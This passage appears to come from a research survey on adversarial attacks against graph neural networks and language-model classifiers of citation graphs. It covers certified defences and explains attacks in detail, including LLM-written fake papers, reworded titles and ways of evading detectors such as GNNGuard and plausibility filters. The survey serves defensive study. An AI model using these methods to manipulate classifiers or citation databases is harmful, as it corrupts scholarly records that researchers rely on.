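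A smoothing certificate can also be easy to misread. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) smoothed classifiers whose content vectors came from language models, on graphs that Metattack had already altered. The certificate in such a test covers further changes to the poisoned graph, but does not show that the classifier would have assigned the same labels if it had been trained on clean data.

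### Certificates against injected papers

A certificate that limits the number of added links is of little use against fake papers with many references. A single fake paper with 20 links would reach a limit of 20, and if smoothing deletes each link with probability 0.9, all 20 are deleted in only 12% of copies. The defender can instead delete whole papers at random, along with their links. Each fake paper then counts once, however many links it has, so the earlier calculation for three added links applies to three fake papers.

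Yuni Lai and colleagues developed certificates of this general type in 2024. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026), these include a smoothing certificate that covers fake nodes added before training. The certificate is collective, meaning that it covers many predictions at once. An ordinary certificate allows for a different attack on each paper, but a collective one takes into account that the attacker must use the same set of fake papers against all of them. It can therefore guarantee that most labels will stay the same even when it cannot guarantee any particular label.

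### Certificates for poisoned training data

Most of these guarantees assume that the classifier's weights are fixed, but in a poisoning attack a single false link could in principle alter every weight. Guarantees against poisoning often rely on dividing the training data among many classifiers, so that each false item can affect only one of them.

To protect against changed links, the defender uses a fixed rule to assign each link to one of $k$ groups, trains a classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. The rule depends only on the content of the two linked papers, so adding a link cannot move the others to different groups. Suppose 501 of 800 classifiers choose one label and 200 choose the runner-up. Each changed link can switch at most one vote from the first label to the second, so after 150 changes the first label still wins, at worst by 351 to 350. Unlike smoothing, this gives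 an exact guarantee, and the same method works for false training labels.

Citation graphs have too little data to divide. For image classifiers, dividing 50,000 training images into 1,000 groups guaranteed 50% accuracy against 392 false labels. Gosch and colleagues found that dividing the labels of Cora-ML into only 80 groups reduced a GCN's accuracy from 78.8% to about 40%. When the links were divided into more than 50 groups, hardly any papers in a group had neighbours, and the classifiers did no better than a network that uses only the text, which false links cannot affect. A partition certificate that Li and colleagues published in 2025 did worse than this text-only network. Another certificate from 2025 covered poisoned content, but only for networks of infinite width, a mathematical idealisation.

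Gosch and colleagues' 2026 method, ST-GPA, fills in missing links and labels within each group. It trains a classifier on the few links available, adds links between papers that this classifier confidently places in the same field, then trains a second classifier on the fuller graph. It adds labels by spreading known ones to neighbouring papers and by using confident predictions. The data added to one group never depend on another group, so a false link still affects only one vote.

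In one set of tests, clean accuracy was around 80% with divided labels, 76% with divided links and 67% with both. The number of groups limits the guarantee, since no prediction can be guaranteed if half the classifiers change their votes.

| Possible changes | Groups | Largest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 80 or 500 | 40 or 250 false labels |
| Links | 800 | 400 changed links |
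| Labels and links | 250 | 125 changes in total |

On Cora-ML, 400 links are 5% of the total, the same budget as in Metattack's main test. Certified accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows and reaches zero beyond 400 links, so ST-GPA guarantees little against an attack of that size. The label certificate also works on ogbn-arxiv, but generating the extra links there takes too much computation. ST-GPA also depends on homophily, and it assumes that the set of papers and their content are clean, so it gives no guarantee against fake papers.

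### Certified budgets and the number of fake papers

For injection, it is more useful to compare numbers of papers. Under simple smoothing, even a unanimous vote guarantees a label against $n$ fake papers only if the defender deletes each paper with a probability above $0.5^{1/n}$. A genuine paper with four neighbours then keeps at least one in fewer than $1-0.5^{4/n}$ of the copies. The table applies this bound to values of $n$ from real manipulation and attack benchmarks.

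| Source of the number | Fake papers | Deletion probability needed | Copies with a genuine neighbour left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The papers containing 50 bought citations | 5 | Over 87% | Under 43% |
| The example attack in the Graph Robustness Benchmark | 20 | Over 96.5% | Under 13% |
| The KDD Cup 2020 limit | 500 | Over 99.8% | Under 0.6% |
| Uploads by five ResearchGate accounts | 2,988 | Over 99.97% | Under 0.1% |

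The last number is too high because it includes some genuine older papers, and few of a manipulator's papers would cite any one target. But a certificate must allow for the worst case, in which all of them cite the same one. If an attack exceeds the budget, the proof no longer applies, though the label may not change. A collective certificate might still protect most labels. For a single paper, however, smoothing against hundreds of fake papers removes nearly all the citation evidence, so the classifier has to rely on the text.

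## The dispute over which attacks are realistic

The attackers assumed in benchmarks often have powers that citation manipulators lack. *AuditVotes* (2025), a method for certifying predictions, assumes an attacker who knows every link, every paper's content and the classifier, and who can add or delete links between any existing papers. Someone who buys citations cannot delete references from printed papers, can rarely add new ones to them, and usually has no classifier to inspect. Bahi argues that robustness is a central concern where attackers are active but a more theoretical concern elsewhere, since real attackers may be unable to change links freely.

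Chen and colleagues add that unrealistic attacks can mislead researchers about defences. Medical papers are unlikely to cite linguistics papers, but an attack may add many such links. A defence can then look strong because it removes links that hardly anyone would create.

The case for worst-case tests is that they can expose a weakness before anyone finds a practical way to exploit it. If a classifier withstands every change a powerful attacker can make, it also withstands a weaker attacker who can make only some of them. Attackers may also turn out to have powers that seem impossible. For example, publishers can change an old paper's reference list in the metadata that databases read.

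However, if a defence relies on something attackers cannot do, a worst-case test that lets them do it will hide the defence's benefit. Research in other fields starts from what attackers can actually do. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) assumes an intruder who controls one computer in a company's network. The intruder can contact other machines, which adds links and nodes to the graph, but cannot edit the graph's data directly. The equivalent for citations would be an attacker who can publish new papers and choose their references.

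### Attackers who cannot see the model

Some researchers have limited what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, Ma, Deng and Mei assume an attacker who sees neither the classifier's weights nor its predictions. The attacker may alter the content of a few papers, none with many links, by adding the same vector $\epsilon$ to each. The attacker's difficulty is deciding which papers to alter.

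Let $M$ be a matrix that averages each paper with its neighbours, and let $B=M^L$ describe $L$ rounds of averaging. Then $B_{ji}$ is the share of paper $i$'s content that reaches paper $j$. Under a simplifying assumption about ReLU, altering the set of papers $S$ flips the label of paper $j$ if

$$\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji}>\theta_j$$

The threshold $\theta_j$ is the paper's margin divided by how strongly $\epsilon$ pushes it towards a wrong label. Choosing $S$ resembles influence maximisation, the problem of picking a few people in a social network to spread an idea as far as possible.

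The attacker does not know the thresholds and so treats them as random. If they are spread evenly over a range that ends at $a$, the best set is the one that maximises

$$\sum_j\min\Big(\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji},\;a\Big)$$

Influence on a paper beyond $a$ does not count, so the attacker does better by spreading the chosen papers across the graph. A greedy search, which adds one paper at a time, works well for this kind of problem because a paper adds less the later it is chosen.

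In one test, the attacker could not alter the 10% of papers with the most links. The GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 85.5% to 68.8%, compared with 77.6% when the attacker chose papers at random. On PubMed, a version of the attack that assumed normally distributed thresholds lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 67.5%, compared with 79.1% for random choices. When the attacker could not alter the top 30%, accuracy was 71.7% on Cora and 74.5% on PubMed. *GAIM* (2024) describes an attack under similar restrictions that chooses both the papers and the changes to their content so as to maximise their influence.

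This attacker still needs a lot of information. To construct $\epsilon$, Ma, Deng and Mei trained 20 stand-in GCNs on labelled data and changed the 2% of content features that mattered most, or about 29 words on Cora. Someone attacking a citation graph could realistically know this much. But the attack also rewrites existing papers, which is unrealistic for citation graphs because people who buy citations do not change the text of older papers. It suits the study's main example, a social network where attackers take over accounts.

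### Link direction and publication dates

In the toy calculation, one fake paper scoring −5 flipped the label of a target with two neighbours because the classifier treated the fake paper's citation as a two-way link. If the classifier uses only the target's own references, and both genuine neighbours are among them, the average stays at +1.

Let $A_{ij}=1$ mean that paper $i$ cites paper $j$. An undirected classifier uses both $A$ and its transpose $A^T$, while a references-only classifier uses only $A$. The fake citation adds a 1 to the fake paper's row in $A$ and leaves the target's row unchanged.

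A two-layer classifier also reads the references of the target's references, but those lists are fixed at publication too. Suppose a 2015 paper cites a 2010 paper. An attacker in 2026 would have to change one of their reference lists to affect the classification of the 2015 paper. If references always point to older papers, a new paper can affect only itself and later papers that cite it, directly or through others. An injected paper therefore cannot change an existing paper's label in a references-only classifier, provided that the classifier's weights stay the same.

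There are several exceptions:

- Retraining on a database that contains fake papers can change the weights, and with them the label of any paper.
- An editor can pressure the author of a genuine new paper into citing a fake one.
- Metadata and dates can be wrong, as with the article dated 2015 that discussed ChatGPT.
- Authors choose their own references, so they can still mislead the classifier about their own new papers.

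Direction and dates do not protect citation metrics in the same way, because these count the links that a references-only classifier ignores.

### Experiments with directed networks

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Trust in Directed Graphs*, tested whether using link direction makes classifiers more robust. Their attacker could add or remove any link except the target's own references. In the main tests, they used PGD to run evasion attacks on 20 random targets in each of ten data splits. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML when the attacker could change as many links as the target had. They designed each attack against either an ordinary GCN or the classifier under test.

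| Classifier | No attack | Attack designed on a GCN | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| GCN | 89.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| GCN, references only | 86.5% | 86.5% | 10.5% |
| GCN, weighted directions | 90.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Soft Median | 91.5% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| Soft Median, weighted directions | 92.0% | 87.0% | 84.5% |

The references-only GCN appeared immune until the attacker adapted to it. At half this budget, 96% of the changes made to attack an ordinary GCN affected citations to the target. Against the references-only version, 66% of the changes affected the reference lists of papers that the target cites.

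Hou and colleagues did not include publication dates in their attack. With dates, the reference lists of old papers would be fixed, so the drop to 10.5% requires an attacker who can edit those papers. The attack is more realistic for social networks and the web, where users can change their outgoing links at any time.

The "weighted directions" versions use both kinds of link but trust references more:

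$$A_\beta=\beta A+(1-\beta)A^T$$

The classifier then divides each row by its sum. Suppose a target has two references, and three fake papers cite it. In a plain average over its neighbours, the fake papers get 60% of the weight. With $\beta=0.8$, each reference counts 0.8 and each citing paper 0.2, so the fake papers get 27%.

A higher $\beta$ reduces the effect of fake citations to the target paper but increases the effect of attacks through the papers it cites. For each of 10,000 samples from Cora-ML, Hou and colleagues calculated the $\beta$ that minimises the stronger of the two effects. The median was 0.79, close to the values that worked best in their tests.

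Weighting the directions helped less on CiteSeer. With the same budget, adaptive attacks reduced the weighted GCN's accuracy to 20.5% and the weighted Soft Median's to 48.0%, compared with 49.0% for a classifier using only text. Using direction also does not guarantee robustness. Three existing directed networks, not designed as defences, reached only 29% to 54% accuracy on Cora-ML under the attack designed on a GCN. Hou and colleagues could not easily test adaptive attacks on these networks, so the networks' real robustness may be lower still.

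### The attacker's knowledge of the training papers

Metattack depends on knowing which papers the defender used for training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, analyzed its changes to a version of Cora with 10% of papers used for training. With a budget of 5% of all links, the attack made 253 changes, and all but two involved a training paper. An outsider would rarely have this information, and Li and colleagues consider it hard to manipulate predictions without it.

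They explain the pattern by looking at neighbourhoods. Let $\tilde x$ be the average content of a paper and its neighbours. In a clean graph, training and test papers with the same label should have similar values of $\tilde x$. The attack drives them apart, which Li and colleagues measure as

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x\mid c),\;p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x\mid c)\big)$$

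where $C$ is the set of labels and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The classifier learns from the altered neighbourhoods of the training papers, and what it learns does not fit the test papers.

This offers an explanation for why Metattack's links do so much more harm than DICE's random links between classes, which Zügner and Günnemann had left open. DICE spreads its changes over the whole graph, so the neighbourhoods of training and test papers change in similar ways.

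Part of Metattack's strength comes from the benchmarks' small training sets. With a budget of 10% of the links, Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 71.6% when 10% of the papers were used for training, but only from 87.2% to 83.1% when half were. PGD kept targeting the training papers in the latter case and lowered accuracy only to 86.9%.

One-way links can make a poisoning attack stronger. Li and colleagues altered Metattack's links so that content passed from test papers to training papers but not the reverse, and the attack did more damage than the two-way original. But in a references-only classifier, the training papers would have to cite the test papers, so the attacker would again have to change published reference lists.

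Researchers also disagree about whether poisoning is a good test. Zügner and colleagues considered it more realistic than evasion for the usual benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues prefer evasion because it leaves the defender a clean graph for comparison. A defender may not notice poisoning, because a model can fit corrupted labels. When Chen and colleagues gave every Cora paper a random label, a GCN still learned to reproduce the training labels almost perfectly. They also doubt that anyone would train on such heavily corrupted data. However, a service that periodically retrains on new papers could face both kinds of attack.

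### Over-robustness

Nearly all attack studies assume that a paper's correct label stays the same however many links the attacker changes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues question this assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023). If links are evidence about a paper's field, changing enough of them should change the best prediction, and a classifier that keeps its old prediction is then wrong.

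The best classification rule is rarely known for real graphs, so the team generated artificial ones with a contextual stochastic block model. Each of 1,000 nodes receives one of two labels at random. Its content vector has 21 numbers drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the label, and the two centres are $K$ standard deviations apart. Two nodes are linked with probability $p=0.63\%$ if they have the same label and $q=0.15\%$ if they have different labels. These values give each node about as many same-label and different-label links as in Cora.

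Because the rules are known, the team could calculate each node's most probable label from its content and links. Each link to a node with a given label multiplies the odds of that label by about $p/q=4.2$. Suppose a node has three links to label A and one to label B, and its content favours A by 3 to 1. The odds are $3\times4.2^2$, or about 53 to 1, in favour of A. Two added links to B reduce them to 3 to 1. A third makes B more probable, so a classifier that still predicts A is wrong.

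Let $f$ be the classifier, $g$ the rule that picks the most probable label, $G$ the clean graph and $G'$ the altered one. In both definitions, $f$ and $g$ agree on the clean graph. The altered graph is adversarial if $g$ keeps its answer and $f$ changes:

$$g(G')=g(G),\qquad f(G')\ne g(G)$$

It is an over-robust example if $g$ changes its answer and $f$ does not:

$$g(G')\ne g(G),\qquad f(G')=g(G)$$

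To measure over-robustness, the team counted how many changes a prediction survives, divided by the node's degree and averaged over the test nodes. If $R(f)$ is this average and $R(f,g)$ counts only changes that leave the most probable label intact, then

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

A classifier that withstands five changes when only the first four preserve the label has an over-robustness of 20%.

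The table shows how often added links changed the most probable label. The last column uses the budget from Nettack's main tests, which is the node's degree plus two. The accuracy figures are the best any classifier could achieve.

| $K$ | Best accuracy, content only | Best accuracy, content and links | Label changes after 1 link | After 3 links | After degree + 2 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
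| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

All the graph neural networks in the study were over-robust. With $K=0.5$ and a budget equal to the node's degree, over-robustness made up 11.4% of the GCN's measured robustness against Nettack and 30.3% against a weak attack, which linked each target to the nodes of the other label with the most similar content. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads known labels along links, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. The team also proved that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when a classifier labels a newly added node, if robustness excludes over-robustness.

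The evidence from real graphs is less direct. In Cora-ML, a GCN's prediction for a typical paper with one link stayed the same after more than ten link changes, even though all the added links connected it to papers in the same wrong class. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most stable predictions are over-robust, but they could not calculate the best answer.

The argument applies less well to citation graphs, because the model assumes that every link arises from the papers' labels, which is not true of bought citations. If ten linguistics papers cite a diabetes paper for money, the paper is still about diabetes, and a classifier that keeps its label is correct. The argument fits social networks better, because a new owner may change what kind of account an account is. The results still affect how to interpret benchmarks. When a classifier fails after an attacker has changed more links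 than a paper originally had, the remaining evidence may favour the wrong label, in which case no classifier that treats all the links as genuine could do better.

### What tests of unnoticeability miss

If large changes can alter the best answer, an attack should at least be hard to notice. Nettack's limit on degrees was an early attempt to ensure this, but Gosch and colleagues point out that such a limit guarantees little. Suppose paper A links to B and paper C links to D. Replacing these with links from A to D and from C to B leaves every paper's degree unchanged. An attacker could rewire the whole graph this way and pass any test of degrees. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker could shuffle the papers' content without changing any degrees.

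In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) checked four tests for detecting attacks. Two compare degrees, one compares homophily, and one compares how often a paper's neighbours are linked to each other. On Cora, the attacker used PGD to find four times as many candidate links as the budget allowed, then added those the test was least likely to detect. This cut the tests' scores by 64% to 100% but weakened the attack by at most two percentage points.

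The four tests were also insensitive because they summarise the whole graph. None gave a statistically significant result until the added links exceeded 10% of the original number, which is more than 500 links on Cora. Nettack's stricter threshold would detect smaller changes in degree, but not two links swapping endpoints, which leaves every node's degree unchanged.

Homophily tests also look at content, but attackers can evade them with Chen and colleagues' homophily penalty. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) found that the penalty works less well when content consists of separate words rather than continuous numbers. The paper's own attack kept homophily close to normal with both kinds of content.

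Defenders can also use Li and colleagues' comparison of training and test papers, which was meant to explain attacks. After Metattack had changed 10% of Cora's links, accuracy was 74.7% when the Jaccard filter cleaned the whole graph and 77.5% when it cleaned only the links around training papers. Cleaning only those links would miss an evasion attack, because the attacker has no reason to target the training papers.

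Jo and colleagues proposed scoring each link separately. Their model learns to distinguish the graph's links from random pairs of papers, and ignores the least plausible links during training because some may be false. Against Metattack on Cora, it scored a genuine link higher than a false one 89% of the time, compared with 84% for plain content similarity, 55% for a model based on node degrees, and 50% for guessing.

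Even so, a defender could not delete every suspicious link without losing many genuine ones. A ranking of about this quality might catch 80% of false links while flagging 15% of genuine ones. If an attacker added 53 links to Cora, or 1% of the total, the defender would catch about 42 of them but also flag almost 800 genuine links. The measure also applies mainly to links between existing papers, not to fake papers.

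*GPromptShield* (2026) discusses training a detector on links generated by attacks, instead of having it check a property that researchers chose in advance and attackers can preserve. The detector may still fail on attacks unlike those in its training data.

| Test | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|
| Degree distribution | Links that exchange ends |
| Homophily | Fake papers with content similar to their neighbours' |
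| Training and test papers compared | Evasion attacks |
| Learned link scores | False links that resemble genuine ones |
| Plausibility of text | A well-written paper with bought references |

None of these tests checks whether a paper cites a later one, or whether several papers have the same reference list. The first check needs publication dates and link directions, which most benchmark experiments discard. The second check helped investigators uncover citation farming on ResearchGate, and it works even when every paper is well written and on topic.

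## Attacks whose fake papers are readable text, from 2024

Earlier injection attacks, such as TDGIA, chose a fake paper's content vector directly. A real database receives a title and an abstract, which the classifier's software turns into a vector, and there may be no text that produces the vector the attacker wants. The fake paper with content (−2, 3) in the earlier example could not exist if the two numbers were word counts, because a word count cannot be negative.

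### Fitting an abstract to chosen words

In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of producing the text. Simply asking a language model for a misleading paper did not work well. Later studies mostly adopted their word-frequency method, WTGIA, in which the attacker first uses a surrogate model to choose the links and a limited number of words for each fake paper. A language model then writes a text that contains the chosen words and avoids words that would work against them.

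The second stage weakens the attack. Suppose the surrogate adds 1 to the wrong field's score for each of 20 chosen words and subtracts 1 for each word typical of the correct field. A bare list of the 20 words scores 20 but doesn't read like an abstract. A fluent abstract might include only 14 of them and need five words from the correct field, so it would score 9. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in WTGIA, which loses strength as its text becomes easier to read.

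*Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much weaker an attack becomes when its fake nodes must be readable text. They built WTGIA on top of TDGIA and compared the two on graphs of Amazon products, with 20 fake products per target. All the targets had correct labels before the attack. On a graph of history books, a GCN mislabelled 42.7% of the targets under TDGIA, which uses unrestricted vectors, and 20.0% under WTGIA, which uses readable texts. On a graph of fitness products, the figures were 41.3% and 10.4%. The attacker knew few labels in these tests, so both surrogates were poor.

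WTGIA's effectiveness also depends on how the classifier represents text. On ogbn-arxiv, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of GIN, a graph neural network, from 63.1% to 48.8% when the content vectors came from word frequencies, but only from 69.0% to 63.4% when they came from a language model. Words that mislead a classifier through their frequencies may have little effect when a language model represents whole sentences.

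### What four later attacks assume

Later researchers mostly stopped fitting text to a vector chosen in advance. In ATAG-LLM, by Lyu and colleagues, a language model writes candidate texts and the attacker chooses among them. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) reuses the content of real nodes. BadGraph, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, rewords existing papers, and *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) plans a paper's text and links jointly.

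| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker changes | Classifiers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAG-LLM | The graph, its text and a few labels | Adds 5 to 20 fake nodes per target, each with one link | A GCN and a version of GNNGuard |
| GraphTextack | The graph and the classifier's predictions | Adds fake nodes equal to 1% to 5% of the graph, before training | Two graph neural networks with content vectors from language models |
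| BadGraph | The graph and its text | Rewords the target's title, adds one link and removes one | Five graph neural networks and two language models |
| S-GAP | The graph, its text and the training labels | Adds one fake paper with up to two links, or edits the target's text and up to two of its links | Three language models adapted to graphs |

Only GraphTextack's attacker can query the classifier. The other three attacks take place after training and must work on a classifier the attacker has never tested.

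### Fluent text as camouflage

In ATAG-LLM, the language model writes several texts within the right general subject. The attacker keeps the one least similar to the target and to the neighbours that matter most for its label. For target $v_0$ and fake node $a$, the similarity is

$$s(v_0,a)=(1-\lambda)\cos(x_0,x_a)+\lambda\sum_i w_i\cos(x_i,x_a)$$

where the $x$ values are content vectors, $w_i$ is the estimated importance of neighbour $i$, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The target's own text therefore has most of the weight.

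The table shows the share of targets that each classifier mislabelled after the attacker added 20 fake products per target. In the "any fluent text" attack, a language model wrote text on the right general subject, with no attempt to make it differ from the target's.

| Attack | History books, GCN | History books, GNNGuard | Fitness, GCN | Fitness, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA (vectors) | 42.7% | 17.1% | 41.3% | 5.9% |
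| Any fluent text | 36.7% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 78.5% |
| ATAG-LLM | 36.2% | 51.2% | 91.1% | 93.9% |

GNNGuard stopped most of TDGIA's fakes but did worse than the undefended GCN against fluent text. The fakes probably pass GNNGuard's similarity check because any two fluent texts about history books have fairly similar vectors. Readable text made WTGIA weaker, but here it also helped the fakes get past the defense. Adding any fluent text caused much of the damage, particularly on the history books, where ATAG-LLM's careful selection did not help against the GCN.

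Lyu and colleagues did not test citation graphs. Product links record which items customers buy or view together, so a seller cannot add them as easily as an author can add references.

In GraphTextack, the attacker chooses a label for each fake node and draws its content vector from those of real nodes with that label. Each vector therefore belongs to an existing text, and the attacker doesn't have to write a new one. In a citation database, the simplest way to get such a vector would be to copy a real abstract, which a plagiarism check could detect.

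Like EvA, GraphTextack keeps a population of candidate attacks and recombines the best ones. It scores each candidate as

$$\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{conf}}+\beta\,\text{PR}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{conf}}$ is the average change in the classifier's confidence within two steps of the fake node, PR is the fake node's PageRank, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their importance. Dropping PageRank made little difference. On a graph of Wikipedia articles, with the largest budget, accuracy after the attack was 61.4% with it and 62.0% without it.

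When GraphTextack added fake papers equal to 5% of the graph, one classifier's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on Cora, from 71.7% to 42.1% on PubMed and from 75.4% to 66.6% on ogbn-arxiv. The best of the 12 competing attacks lowered it to 62.6%, 43.1% and 66.7%, so GraphTextack led by about one point at most. WTGIA came second on PubMed, so readable text can reduce accuracy a lot when there is enough of it.

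These budgets are large. On ogbn-arxiv, 5% is almost 8,500 fake papers, nearly three times as many as the five ResearchGate accounts uploaded. The attacker also needs predictions for graphs that already contain each candidate, and an outsider could get these from a live service only by publishing the candidates first. Because the attack comes before training, the attacker queries one classifier and a later one is trained on the fakes, so this setup matches only a service that retrains from time to time.

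### Rewording real papers

BadGraph leaves the number of papers unchanged. For each target, the attacker finds a small group of papers very different from it, and a language model picks the least related one. The target gains a link to that paper, loses the link to its most closely related neighbour, and gets a new title closer to the other paper's field. In one example, a paper on separating mixed signals gained a link to a paper on type systems in genetic programming. Chen, Wang and colleagues put the cost at about $0.0009 per target.

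The table shows accuracy after changing the title, the links or both. The GCN used content vectors from a language model. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, classified papers from a description of the graph, without training on it.

| Graph | Classifier | No attack | Title only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 87.1% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 56.0% |
| Cora | DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 25.6% | 67.0% | 17.0% |
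| ogbn-arxiv | GCN | 67.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% | 59.3% |
| ogbn-arxiv | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.6% | 44.3% | 55.6% | 22.9% |

In every row, changing both the title and the links lowered accuracy by more than the two separate losses added together. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy fell 7 points with the new titles, 9 with the new links, and 31 with both. Part of the damage comes from the title and the link pointing to the same wrong field. When Chen, Wang and colleagues took the title's new keyword from a different paper than the one they linked to, the GCN's accuracy was 63.9% instead of 56.0%.

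The 76.3% drop that Chen, Wang and colleagues report is DeepSeek-V3's loss of accuracy on Cora, relative to its original accuracy. It is hard to say how much of this drop is error, because a reader who sees only a new title describing another field might also choose that field. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues raised the same problem about links. It is more serious here because the attack deliberately changes what the paper appears to be about.

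The evidence that BadGraph is hard to notice is also weak. On ogbn-arxiv, the attack on 1,000 papers lowered average homophily per link only from 0.8184 to 0.8182, but it changed just 0.17% of the links, so the average over the whole graph could not have moved much. The added links join papers the attacker picked because they were unrelated, so checking individual links might reveal them.

### Why S-GAP plans text and links together

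Earlier attacks usually choose a fake paper's links and write its text separately, so the abstract may give no reason for the citation. A GCN would still average the fake paper's features with those of its neighbors, but a language model that reads both papers' texts may treat the fake one as irrelevant. Li, Zheng and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes such attacks easier to notice and less effective.

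S-GAP starts with a short plan that names a subject to keep from the target and a competing subject to introduce. If the target is about diabetes and the competing subject is neural networks, a fake paper about predicting diabetes with neural networks would have an obvious reason to cite the target, while one about neural networks alone would not. S-GAP uses the same plan to choose links and write the text.

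The attacker then tries several versions on a surrogate model. If $c$ is the label that the surrogate $f$ gave target $v$ on the clean graph $G$, the score of an altered graph $G'$ is

$$J=f(G,v)_c-f(G',v)_c$$

If the surrogate's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.65, the score is 0.25. One language model writes comments on the outcome, and another uses them to revise the plan.

To measure plausibility, Li, Zheng and colleagues had a language model read the texts at both ends of each link and rate the connection from 1 to 6. The table shows how often genuine links and links from fake papers got a high rating (5 or 6). It also shows the range of success rates across the three classifiers, counting only targets that the classifier had labelled correctly.

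| Graph | Genuine links rated high | S-GAP's links rated high | Best competing attack's links rated high | Success, one fake paper | Success, edited target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 66.9% | 69.4% | 4.3% | 3.2–7.1% | 45.0–50.7% |
| PubMed | 87.1% | 61.2% | 6.8% | 0.6–2.8% | 47.8–56.9% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 63.9% | 67.6% | 3.2% | 3.3–12.7% | 23.5–30.3% |

S-GAP greatly improved plausibility, but its fake papers did only slightly more damage than those of competing attacks. Averaged over all the graphs, including one of Amazon products, its success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the best competing attack's when it edited the target, but only 1.25 points higher when it added a fake paper. The 7-point average improvement that Li, Zheng and colleagues report combines these two results. A manipulator who can publish a paper but cannot rewrite someone else's would get the smaller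 gain.

A plausibility filter would not solve the defender's problem either. Keeping only high-rated links would remove about a third of Cora's genuine ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues tested a milder filter that undid link changes rated 1 or 2, but S-GAP kept at least 85% of its success rate. The ratings come from a language model, which might overrate text that another language model wrote.

### Classifiers that use language models

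Classifiers can use language models in two ways. In some, the language model turns each paper's text into a content vector, and a graph neural network then classifies the paper. In others, the language model itself classifies the paper, using its text and information about its neighbours. The results of three studies on how well these classifiers resist attack seem to conflict over whether text or links are more vulnerable.

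*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* covers classifiers in which a graph neural network makes the prediction. It combines eight ways of producing content vectors with three networks, and compares them with a baseline that uses simpler vectors, such as word counts. The baseline's largest relative loss of accuracy was 15.49% after Metattack changed 20% of the links, and 7.93% after an attack on the text. These two maxima come from different graphs and networks. The text attack caused its largest loss on a graph of computer science papers from 2023 onwards, where Metattack caused a larger loss of 11.6% in the same network.

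Vectors from language models usually reduced the damage. On the graph of newer papers, E5-Large vectors cut the GCN's relative loss under Metattack from 11.6% to 4.2%. Those papers appeared after many of the language models were trained, so the models had probably not memorised the papers' subject areas.

In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 classifiers on six graphs that were absent from the classifiers' training data. They attacked only after training, and used a language model to rewrite the texts of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes. Under the text attacks, graph neural networks lost an average of 8.28% of their accuracy. Language models lost 21.19% when given the graph as a written description and 20.27% when given it as numerical codes. Attacks on links reduced the accuracy of graph neural networks more, by an average of 18.37%, compared with 3.10% and 2.45% for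 the two types of language model, respectively.

These text attacks rewrote an average of 23% of the nodes, so a loss of about 20% is close to the most they could cause directly. On Cora, rewriting 40% of the test papers reduced the accuracy of the language model Llama 3.1 from 65.7% to 40.2%. This relative loss of 39% suggests that the model mislabelled nearly every rewritten paper it would otherwise have labelled correctly. As with BadGraph, some of the rewritten papers may no longer have read like papers in their original field.

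Link attacks caused small losses on average, but their effects varied widely between models. Among the five language models that received the graph as codes, two lost about 14% and 15% of their accuracy, while the other three gained 5% or 6%. One of those three, LLaGA, had little accuracy to lose, because it scored only 14.8% on Cora before any attack, about what random guessing among seven labels would give.

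LLaGA did far better in *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which trained it on the graph used for testing. Its accuracy on Cora was 87.8% before any attack. Replacing a few words in each paper with near-synonyms reduced this to 46.7%, and changing links with Nettack reduced it to 50.0%, so a language model that makes the decision can still depend heavily on links. Nettack barely affected GraphPrompter, another language-model classifier, on PubMed, where accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.1%, but the word replacements reduced it to 72.2%.

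| Study | Timing | What makes the decision | Relative loss, links | Relative loss, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning study, largest baseline losses | Before training | Graph neural network | 15.5% | 7.9% |
| ZeroGAR, average | After training | Graph neural network | 18.4% | 8.3% |
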